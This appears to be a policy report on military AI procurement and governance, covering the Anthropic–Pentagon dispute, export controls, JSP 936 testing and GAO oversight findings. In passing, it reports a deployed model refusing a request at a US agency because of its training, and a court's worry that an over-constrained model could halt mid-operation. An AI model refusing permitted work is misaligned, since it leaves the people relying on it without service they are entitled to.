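Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. It also argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

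In the California case, Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the evidence did not support the fear of a remote switch-off. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. An installed model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, as one did in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The Pentagon therefore controlled the copy it had, but it lacked permission for two uses and depended on Anthropic for every improvement.

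Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of them while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

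On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and blocked both the federal ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

A month later the Washington court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could stop unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. One of the judges had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.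 Every frontier model is a black box, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that falls out of favour. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged from the court's record, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably grant the request. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own sensitive contracts but do not let it stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

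Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, though he had an obvious interest in describing the change as a success. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

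Both sides had defensible positions on the contract. Commanders cannot plan around a limit if they do not know how a company will interpret it in an emergency, and a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. Buyers and sellers who disagree like this usually stop doing business, and the Pentagon did find other suppliers. The designation went much further, and two courts disagreed about whether it was lawful.

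The effect of "any lawful use" clauses on the market is uncertain. Holland & Knight points out that they conflict with the usage policies that commercial AI companies commonly have. Some firms may decide that a defence contract is not worth the risk to their civilian business. Others will accept the clause, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

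Foreign customers can lose access to a model even when the supplier wants to serve them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), the company concluded that it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and customers regained access to the two models the next day.

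The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and users who could fall back on Opus 4.8 kept a service, though of somewhat lower quality. No allied defence ministry appears to have said whether it was using the two models. The timing was awkward for Britain, whose defence leaders had told staff only two days earlier that they aimed to provide frontier models at every security classification. Allies also had little information to plan with, because the American government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

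The clauses that CSIS proposes would not have prevented this, because they bind the supplier, which has to obey its own government. Escrow might fail too, since sending the weights to Britain could require an export licence. Disclosure would help more, because a planning tool from a British company may run on an American model without its users knowing, and the MOD cannot prepare to lose a model it does not know it uses. JSP 936 already requires staff to assess foreign export controls, so that the MOD stays free to maintain, modify and operate its AI.

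Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, reported that the order strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain cannot rely on allies and needs to build more of the technology itself, starting with better funding for start-ups.

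### Four ways to obtain a model

A ministry can buy AI models abroad, fund the development of models at home, download open-weight models (those whose weights are public), or use several suppliers at once.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying abroad | The best models, with little money up front | Exposure to the supplier's terms and a foreign government's rules | Either can cut off access |
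| Building at home | National control | Very high development costs, and probably weaker models | The computers still need foreign chips |
| Open-weight models | Nobody can remotely withdraw a copy the ministry holds | The ministry pays for computers, engineers and security checks | The developer may stop publishing new versions |
| Several suppliers | Competition, and something to fall back on | The ministry has to connect and test every model | One event may stop them all |

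Building at home makes most sense for small specialised models, where a ministry's own data matter more than computing power. A British frontier model is much less realistic, because the Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million for a whole industry and the leading American developers each spend many times that in a year. A ministry that uses an open-weight model has to decide how far to trust the developer, which may be in a rival country, and needs staff who can check the model for hidden behaviour.

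The Pentagon has chosen several suppliers, but how much protection this gives depends on whether the same event could stop all of them. In an invented example, each American supplier has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year for its own reasons, and there is a 5 percent chance that an American order cuts off every foreign customer. A fallback model that a British ministry runs itself also has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, but American orders do not affect it.

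| What the British ministry uses | Chance of having no model at some point |
|---|---|
| One American supplier | 14.5% |
| Two American suppliers | 6.0% |
| Three American suppliers | 5.1% |
| One American supplier and its own fallback | 1.5% |

The table assumes that any failures in a year overlap. The third American supplier hardly reduces the risk, whereas a fallback outside American control cuts it by about three-quarters compared with two American suppliers. The fallback can be a weaker model, because one that summarises logistics reports slightly less well is still much better than none.

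The calculation also assumes that staff can switch at once. The Pentagon needed more than six months, even with orders from its leadership. A second model is therefore useful in an emergency only if the ministry has already connected it, tested it and let people practise with it. This work has to be repeated as new versions come out. If four suppliers each release a new version every two months, someone has to test 24 versions a year, and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

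Few ministries could afford to run their own fallback for every AI tool, and they don't need to. If an office loses its drafting assistant for three weeks, people can write their own reports. But a headquarters that has reorganised its targeting around a model, and no longer has enough staff to do the work by hand, needs a fallback that it runs itself and uses regularly.

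## Testing, approval and responsible use

A ministry that has secured a model and a fallback still has to find out whether soldiers can rely on the model. Before a system enters service, someone has to show that it works well enough in the conditions where the forces will use it, that it fails safely in other conditions, that an enemy cannot easily deceive it, and that its use is lawful. Once the system is in service, someone has to show that it still meets these requirements.

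A test at delivery covers one version of a model in one set of conditions, and both can change within weeks. Engineers also have to rely more on testing than they do with ordinary software, where they can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936, warns that this link is often lost in machine learning. Engineers cannot confirm from a model's weights that it will recognise a lorry under a tarpaulin, so they have to test it on covered lorries.

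### One system through JSP 936

In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) invited companies to compete to supply software that detects military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones. The official notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, names TF RAID as the sponsor. The requirements below come from JSP 936, but the details of the swarm are invented.

The team begins with an ethical risk assessment, which combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. The rating decides who has to approve the project:

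| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or organisation responsible for the project |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

A cheap project can still go to a minister for approval, because cost does not decide the level of approval. AI that contributes to the use of force also gets special attention, and the swarm would probably need approval from near the top.

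A weakness of the rating is that it depends on "residual" risk, the risk that remains if every control works as intended. Suppose the software sometimes mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and the control is an operator who confirms each target. An operator with a clear picture and a minute to look at it will catch most mistakes, but one who is watching eight drones and has five seconds for each target will miss many of them. The team could still give both arrangements the same rating. The approver should therefore ask for evidence about the operators as well as the software.

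Next, the team defines the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The swarm might look for vehicles, but not people, in daylight, over farmland without snow. The team sets performance targets for these conditions and builds in limits, such as having the drones stop searching at dusk. A narrow domain is easier to test, but an enemy who learns about it can avoid detection by moving at night.

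Every model intended for real use must come with information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. The MOD's template for this is called a model card. A useful card for the swarm would record that the detector misses a third of vehicles under camouflage nets. This information matters most when a unit that has never met the developers wants to reuse the model.

The directive requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on one and check their progress on another, and an independent team verifies the result on the third. The tests have to cover the whole domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside it. This can take many trials. A detector that makes no serious mistake in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Five kinds of weather, four of terrain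 and three times of day make 60 combinations, so even 300 trials in each would add up to 18,000. A team can run that many on recorded video but not with real drones, so it has to use its flights mainly to test what video cannot show, such as how the swarm behaves when an enemy jams its radios.

Each part of defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. As part of approval, the army's Responsible AI Senior Officer has to understand and accept the risk when the swarm passes from its developers to an army unit. Security approval for the network is a separate decision.

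Once the swarm is in service, the unit has to monitor both its performance and the conditions around it. Performance is hard to monitor in combat, because the unit may never learn about a vehicle that the drones failed to spot. Conditions are easier to monitor, because soldiers can see, for example, that snow has fallen, and can stop relying on the detector until somebody has tested it in snow. If the system behaves outside acceptable limits, the unit must stop using it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

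After retraining, the team has to test old abilities as well as new ones, because a model can lose one while gaining another. For example, retraining might raise detection in snow from 55 to 85 percent but lower it in summer fields from 90 to 80. The average would rise by ten points, but the detector would be worse for a summer battle. The team also has to demonstrate the system again after changing the processor or operating system. It repeats the risk assessment only when a change could alter the overall risk. Retraining for snow might need only new tests, whereas letting the swarm choose its own targets would send the project back for approval.

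JSP 936 is more flexible in practice than this sequence suggests. It does not cover low-risk office tools, and its cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### What the AI Model Arena adds

The MOD is running the swarm competition through the AI Model Arena, which lets it compare models before it buys one. The DAIC developed the Arena with the British company Advai and a government investment fund. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

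Companies usually win contracts with written proposals, which favours firms with experienced bid writers. In the Arena, the MOD instead judges how the models perform. According to the notice, the first round would use a supplied dataset and run from 16 September to 11 October. The remaining companies would then spend about two weeks working with military users on more realistic data, with further development in early 2027. This is fast by the standards of defence procurement, and small firms should benefit.

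A system that scores well in the Arena still needs fuller testing before it is approved for deployment. The Ministry of Defence expects the Arena eventually to give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. This seems optimistic for a drone swarm, because a dataset cannot show how tired operators will respond to false alarms.

Comparing many models also tends to exaggerate the winner's accuracy. Suppose 100 equally good models each detect 80 percent of vehicles, and the Arena tests each on 400 images. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best will typically score about 85 percent by luck alone. Testing the winner again on new images would reveal this with little extra effort. The MOD should also change the images between rounds, because companies that receive feedback can tune their models to the test.

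### How far practice matches policy

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements from the responsible AI officers in its organisations and describes the work as at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had built JSP 936 into their existing checks. All the officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified people as the biggest difficulty. Officials also reported inconsistent contract terms, and were still turning general policy into guidance for particular uses. The DAIC has published a practitioner's handbook that may help with that guidance. The law firm Burges Salmon says the handbook covers a system's whole life.

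The ministry concludes that its governance matches its level of AI activity. Readers cannot check this, because the ministry does not publish how many systems it has rated, approved or stopped. The officers are also reporting on organisations they are responsible for. Their frankness about skills makes the account more believable, but an outside audit would be much stronger evidence.

In October 2026 GAO reported on "Responsible AI", the US Department of Defense's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts in the central office for this work, including an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026 the department had filled three of them, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials thought they were unlikely to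 fill the rest during a reorganisation. The individual services do most of the work, but three people are very few to support a department with hundreds of uses of AI.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and still has no charter. Air Force officials told GAO that during this gap, while trying to set up their own oversight, they had trouble finding out what other parts of the department were doing.

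GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI system each:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Had they at least begun to set up an oversight body? | Nine had |
| Had they taken steps towards oversight activities? | Seven had |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Had their office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
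| Did any of the system's requirements match the department's responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |

GAO cautions that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Still, more organisations had begun creating an oversight body than had identified the risks it would oversee, probably because setting up a committee is easier than analysing a system. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show what Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 changed. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but GAO gives no date for either.

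Toffert, Klotz and colleagues at Oxford (2026) reviewed more than 1,000 publications in *Seven Barriers to The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, and see problems like these as parts of a larger one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI ethics in defence faces a paradox* (2026) lists structural problems, vague concepts, strategic pressures, and shortages of skills and dedicated money among the seven barriers. The researchers argue that the barriers reinforce one another, so when a ministry fixes one, the pressure moves to the next. They recommend more coherent governance, investment in staff and expertise, and ethical oversight throughout a system's life. The MOD funded four of the five researchers through Dstl.

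Their argument contains two claims that lead to different advice. If barriers reinforce one another, removing one should weaken the others, so a ministry can benefit from starting almost anywhere. If removing one barrier only shifts the pressure to another, each removal achieves little until the last. A review of publications can show which barriers experts describe, but it cannot measure the effect of removing one. The British and American evidence gives some support to starting with people. Writing the council's charter would not by itself produce staff, but more staff could write the charter, finish some of the 29 actions and help the services assess risks.

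### The case for speed and the case for assurance

Hegseth's January memorandum ranks the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of imperfect systems. GAO adds that it redefined Responsible AI to mean using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The case for speed needs three premises:

1. Rivals who adopt AI sooner will gain a real military advantage.
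2. Testing and approval cause much of the delay.
3. Forces can find and correct faults during use, at an acceptable cost.

Rivals could plausibly gain an advantage, but they would have to adopt AI, not merely issue it. Testing often causes less delay than funding, as with the tool that waits 19 months for a budget. The most important premise is that faults can be corrected, and whether that holds depends on the system. Staff can correct a bad paragraph in a report, but the first sign of a fault in a weapon may be a destroyed ambulance. Software faults also repeat. Tired soldiers make different mistakes on different days, but every copy of a detector has the same blind spot, so an enemy who finds it can exploit it everywhere at once.

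Steckler, GAO and the DoD's 2022 plan argue instead that AI helps only if people use it, that people avoid systems they distrust, and that testing gives them grounds for trust. If so, testing would speed adoption. The warship captain who delayed an AI update fits this argument well. But people can trust systems that have had little testing. GenAI.mil, for instance, became popular without any published independent evaluation. Testing is more reliable at making trust accurate, which sometimes means reducing it. A sentry is better off doubting a detector that misses a third of vehicles.

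Other critics care less about the users' trust than about the people on the receiving end. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that armed forces are already bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the harm to civilians. The critics' case also depends on several premises:

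1. The people who suffer from a mistake often have no say in whether the forces use the system.
2. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take all feasible precautions, which takes human judgement.
3. Faster targeting leaves less time for that judgement.
4. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking.

The point about who suffers is strong, because an operator can be satisfied with a system that endangers civilians. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* sets out the legal premise. Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* applies the premise about time to ASGARD. The system may find tanks on an open plain during an exercise, but the choices would be much harder in a city.

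Supporters can reply that people also make terrible mistakes under fire, and that software might make fewer. JSP 936 allows a team to argue this by showing that the risk is no greater than with the human decision the software replaces. But a lower error rate does not guarantee less harm. A headquarters that attacks 100 targets with a 4 percent error rate makes four mistakes. If AI cuts the rate to 1 percent and lets the headquarters attack 1,000 targets, it makes ten.

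Official policy also does not settle how much human judgement is enough. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while Britain requires "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. Either phrase could describe an officer who studies a target for ten minutes or one who looks at it for ten seconds.

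GAO's evidence supports the critics' claim that safeguards already lag, but only for American staffing and planning. It does not show how often AI has contributed to harming civilians. Britain publishes too little for anyone outside its defence ministry to judge whether its safeguards lag.

### Six years for a drone helicopter

Steckler uses Fire Scout, a US Navy drone helicopter, as an example of slow testing. The version in question first flew in 2013 and was cleared for operations in 2019. There were reasons for both caution and speed. A helicopter that lands badly on a warship can kill sailors and start a fire, so the Navy could not simply issue it and wait for feedback. But Fire Scout carried no crew, and the Navy could test it over empty sea at much less risk than a crewed helicopter.

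The two dates alone do not show whether the tests were excessive, because that depends on how the 72 months were spent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 months went on testing, 22 on repairing faults that the tests had found, and 30 on waiting for ships, test ranges and signatures. Removing the waits would save 30 months without cutting any tests, whereas halving the tests would save ten months and might leave some faults for sailors to discover.

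### Telling a needless delay from a safeguard

Officials can put four questions to any step in testing or approval:

1. What result would lead the ministry to change, restrict or reject the system? If no result would, the step is a formality.
2. Does anyone already have the answer, for this version of the system and these conditions?
3. If the system has a fault and the ministry skips the step, who gets hurt, and can anyone undo the harm?
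4. How much of the time goes on work, and how much on waiting?

A step is a safeguard if it could change the decision and answers an open question about serious harm, but it may still take too long. Suppose that in wartime a new detector would save two lives a month, and testing it takes three months, so the delay would lead to six deaths. If there is a 20 percent chance that the test will find a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, it saves ten lives on average and is worth the wait. If the same test took six months, the delay would lead to 12 deaths, more than the test would prevent on average. In peacetime the delay would lead to few deaths or none, so even the six-month test would be worthwhile.

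These numbers can only be estimated, and the calculation does not override the legal duty to take precautions to protect civilians, however urgent the need. But the calculation does show why a ministry should try to speed up a useful test before it considers dropping the test. Ready-made test data and permanent test ranges would help, as would letting units use the system in conditions where it has already passed testing while other tests continue.

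If records show that a check has not changed a decision on any of the last 50 systems, it may be a waste of time, or suppliers may be careful because they know it is coming. For low-risk systems, the ministry can find out which by applying the check to a random one in five and watching whether the unchecked systems start to develop more faults.

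## Skills, careers and leadership

A ministry needs skilled people to run a check like that and to carry out almost every other remedy. But an "AI skills shortage" can mean several things, so a ministry that hires fifty programmers may still have nobody who can write a sensible contract.

### Five groups of people

| Group | What they need to know | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | How to train, adapt and repair models | The forces wait for a supplier whenever the enemy changes something |
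| Buyers | What AI can do, what it costs to run and which rights to ask for | The ministry buys a product that meets the specification but doesn't help |
| Testers | How models fail and how an enemy might fool them | Soldiers discover the faults |
| Commanders | When to rely on AI and when to overrule it | They refuse good tools or trust bad ones |
| Ordinary users | How to do their own job with the tool and notice its mistakes | The tool sits unused, or its errors end up in reports |

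In Britain, the people who understood AI and the people who bought it tended to work in different organisations. In *Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*, Jouan, Palicka and Black told a parliamentary inquiry that most of the MOD's technical knowledge of AI lay with Dstl and the DAIC, while programme owners in the services decided what their systems had to do. A Dstl scientist may know that a model won't run on a vehicle's small computer, but this helps only if the programme owner hears it before signing the contract.

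Testers are easy to cut because people often don't notice their absence until something fails. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut nearly 74 percent of its staff, according to Steckler.

Commanders have had little preparation for using AI. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) reports that about forty of the MOD's senior leaders had taken a digital leadership course by March 2024, and that the course included only one session on AI.

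To train users, the US Army opened a three-week course on small drones in 2025 and runs it six times a year. One class that August had 28 soldiers. At that size, the course would train about 170 people a year. Soldiers in Ukraine told Steckler that a pilot needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective.

### Pay, clearance and postings

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that people leaving companies for some important civil service technology jobs would have to take a pay cut of almost half. The MOD has since introduced a pay framework that can add up to £18,000 a year for certain grades. Its Second Permanent Secretary said this brought pay into line with the private-sector median. But half of comparable private jobs pay more than the median, and the best specialists can get those jobs. In a hypothetical case where a company pays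 £110,000 and the ministry's basic salary is £60,000, the full £18,000 would close about a third of the gap.

Companies attract postgraduates with more than pay. Toby Breckon, who teaches computer vision at Durham University, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that postgraduates often choose companies that offer flexible hours, city-centre offices and the freedom to publish their research. Defence can offer a sense of mission and unusual problems to work on, but recruiters can't say much about secret work.

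Security clearance requirements further shrink the pool of available staff. Many of the people who study or work on AI in Britain are not British nationals, which can keep them off sensitive projects. Even dull work such as labelling training data can require cleared staff. The British company Faculty suggested that reservists could label some of the less sensitive material. It also said that vetting of individuals had recently improved, but small firms still struggled to get their computer systems certified.

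Armed forces also tend to move officers to new jobs every two or three years, so that future commanders see many parts of the service. This is a reasonable way to prepare generals, but it fits badly with the pace of procurement. An officer on a two-year posting might complete a successful trial in six months. If the money takes another 19 months, as in the American budget example, it arrives a month after the officer has left. The successor did not choose the tool, has to learn it and will get little credit if it works.

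An officer who stays in one post long enough to bring an AI tool into service may hurt their chances of promotion. Steckler cites a finding that graduates of the US Army's AI scholar programme had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole. The Army has since created careers in AI and robotics, but its AI officers need graduate-level education, and Hegseth has stopped the Pentagon from paying for places at several top universities. Its robotics technicians will serve only at brigade level and above, not alongside the soldiers who fly the drones.

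The other approach is to let specialists come and go. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told MPs that nobody would join at 16 and spend 20 years on military pay while becoming a global expert in AI. Simona Soare, of Lancaster University, proposed bringing people in from companies for four to six years. This suits a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly, since each newcomer arrives with recent experience. But someone who comes from a supplier and plans to return there shouldn't be choosing between that supplier and its rivals. An industry witness who liked the idea of such "zig-zag" careers admitted that earlier attempts had been difficult.

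### The Defence Committee's inquiry

Some of the evidence in the committee's January 2025 report was almost a year old, because MPs had heard it in February and March 2024, before a general election interrupted the work. Several witnesses worked for companies that sell AI to the MOD and would gain if it bought faster. Their complaints still deserve attention, partly because the minister responsible for MOD procurement accepted that it had further to go.

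The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the MOD had pockets of excellence but too often treated AI as a novelty. It found very little information on which AI skills the ministry thought it needed. This may be its most useful finding, because the right remedy depends on which of the five groups has the shortage. For instance, a pay supplement might attract builders but would not help a brigadier who has had one lesson on AI.

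The MPs asked the MOD to map the skills that British defence has and lacks, create viable careers for specialists, set up placements with industry and give AI more time in officers' education. They also wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it.

The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's reply in April as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). Some of what the committee wanted has since happened, though not necessarily because the committee asked for it. The Chief of the Defence Staff now commands the service heads, and the leaders' letter of June 2026 promised a revised skills framework and changes to careers and military education.

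Progress on the skills themselves is harder to see. The MOD first promised a skills framework in 2022. Three years later, its responsible AI officers still named a lack of qualified people as their biggest difficulty. The MOD could make progress much easier to judge by publishing how many AI posts it has, how many it has filled and how long people stay in them.

### Losing a tenth of the civilian staff

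In early 2025 the American defence department set out to cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent. Steckler's estimate that it lost roughly 8 percent now looks low. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports a fall from 793,155 people to 714,780 over the year, or 9.9 percent. DefenseScoop cites another GAO figure of 10.7 percent. The two figures probably differ in how they count staff on unpaid leave.

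About 46,000 people resigned under schemes that gave them months of paid leave in return. The department also froze most hiring and took on about 34,000 civilians in 2025, some 59,000 fewer than usual, so the freeze shrank the workforce more than the resignations did. This was probably bad for AI adoption in particular, because new recruits are often the people who know the latest tools.

Voluntary resignation also makes it hard for managers to choose who leaves. People with good job offers elsewhere have the most reason to resign, and AI specialists tend to have such offers. Managers could refuse applications, and the department approved about three-quarters of them, but managers had little time to decide. Officials told GAO that the first list of applicants may have included people who had only asked a question or whose email had sent an out-of-office reply. About 550 Army employees on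 the list said they had never applied.

The department probably can't say how many AI specialists it lost. In December 2023 GAO found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and GAO still lists its recommendation to do so as open. Officials said the cuts had some benefits, such as better organisation, but also strained capacity. The department had no plan to study the lessons from the cuts, but it agreed to make one.

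AI may in time let fewer people do the same work, as supporters of the cuts might argue. But the saving on reports to Congress, worked out earlier from an official's figures, came to about 160 full-time jobs. The department would need nearly 500 savings of that size to make up for the 78,000 people who left.

### Helicopters, drones and promotion

Military culture, which people often blame for slow adoption, explains little unless one looks at what the military rewards. The US Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones is a good example because it began with a success.

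In Iraq in 2006, the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade teamed Apache attack helicopters with the drones of a unit called Task Force ODIN. A.T. Ball, the brigade's commander, who has since retired, told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked together. Success meant killing the enemy without American casualties. This is a commander's account of his own unit, with no published data behind it, and the combined teams may have had better crews or easier missions.

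Ball attributed the results to flexibility. Soldiers kept modifying the drones as needs arose, for example by turning them into radio relays in areas that ground masts couldn't reach.

The Army took a more rigid approach and tried to make the pairing permanent. From 2014 it began putting Apaches under the same command as the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone, mainly to fill in for a scout helicopter it was retiring. Steckler (2026), who served in one of the squadrons, describes the result in *Army Aviation’s Wasted Decade*. The Shadow was noisy, took too long to launch, needed a solid runway and couldn't fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. Some squadrons left their Shadows behind when they deployed to the Middle East. The Army kept the arrangement until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

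The drone's faults explain why the pairing failed, but not why the Army took a decade to end it. Steckler argues that it took so long because people gained nothing by reporting honestly. The Army promoted officers who persevered and reported success, so those in the squadrons feigned progress. When more senior officers questioned the project, their own superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort. Steckler's squadron became the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but in an exercise arranged around the drone's limits.

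The people who knew the Shadow drone best had the least standing. Helicopter pilots were officers and warrant officers with long training, whereas drone operators were enlisted soldiers on lower pay who also did the menial jobs that came with their rank. Units investigated a Shadow crash almost as thoroughly as a helicopter crash, although the drone carried no crew, and these investigations discouraged anyone from finding out what it could do.

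Such incentives can hide a failure from the generals in charge. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad result has to get past four commanders to reach them, and each passes it on 60 percent of the time. The generals will hear about it only 13 percent of the time. If ten squadrons have the same problem, the generals can expect to hear from one or two. The rest will seem to be coping, so the generals may reasonably conclude that the squadrons that reported trouble have poor leaders.

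Steckler wants promotion boards to reward candour and soldiers to be able to report failures anonymously. Both would help, but a complaint doesn't show whether the tool is bad or the unit simply dislikes change. The Royal Navy's battleship admirals, for example, could have written harsh reports about the aircraft carrier. How units use a tool is often better evidence. A squadron that leaves its drones behind when it goes to war shows what it thinks of them, and nobody has to risk a career by criticising them in writing. An army could likewise record which AI tools its units still use after an exercise ends and the inspectors leave.

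### Where to put the AI office

Only senior leaders can change incentives like these, and ministries disagree about how close to them the AI office should be.

The US Department of Defense has tried three arrangements for its central AI office since 2018. In June that year it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer, to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. The centre then merged with three other offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which began work by February 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). It reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second most senior official. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary moved it down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

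The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the 2018 centre, said it signalled to the forces that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters expected it to bring research and deployment closer together. The office now ranks lower, but it has a clearer way to win disputes. Five months after the move, Hegseth gave the CDAO its power over data, and the Under Secretary who hears refusals is now the CDAO's boss.

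Britain's DAIC has had less authority. Its head was a one-star officer, several ranks below the service chiefs, and some witnesses didn't know where it was based or whether it had premises. The services had their own AI centres. Stringer complained in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) that each service could go its own way, and compared the result to "digital baubles on an analogue Christmas tree". The trade body techUK told MPs it was unclear whether the DAIC could make the services follow a common approach.

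Two engineering firms, KBR and Frazer-Nash, wanted the MOD to appoint one senior official to coordinate the work. Stringer thought an official responsible only for AI would produce a lot of conferences, and wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to do the job instead. Stringer's objection is sound, because someone in charge of AI alone can't change how the army trains or whom it promotes. But the Chief of the Defence Staff may not have time to settle detailed disputes, such as one over repair records.

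In 2024 France created AMIAD, a more independent agency for defence AI. It answers directly to the armed forces minister, and its own engineers develop much of its AI.

| | CDAO (United States) | DAIC (Britain) | AMIAD (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | The National Armaments Director's organisation | Armed forces minister |
| Money | Pays for shared tools, while the services keep their own budgets | Runs its own projects, with no control over the services' programmes | Has its own budget |
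| Data | Can order its release | Offers shared services and advice | Has its own secure computers, but the services collect most of the data |
| People | Provides training, while the services find their own specialists | Supports skills across defence, but does not decide postings or promotions | Hires its own engineers |

AMIAD can build a tool without first persuading a service to pay for it, which should help it start quickly. It could still run into the gearbox team's problem when a service has to take over the tool. None of the three offices controls military promotions, so none could have fixed the incentives that kept the Shadow going.

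There is very little evidence that any of these arrangements works better than the others. The nearest comparison is the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American forces. Senior officials reportedly said that reporting to the research chief had "impeded its influence", and Congress ordered the unit to report directly to the Secretary. But officials have an interest in arguing for a more senior boss. GenAI.mil offers some evidence that seniority matters less, since it gained more than a million users after the CDAO's demotion. It was also backed by a personal order from Hegseth, which suggests that a leader's support can make up for a lower place in the hierarchy, at least while that leader stays.

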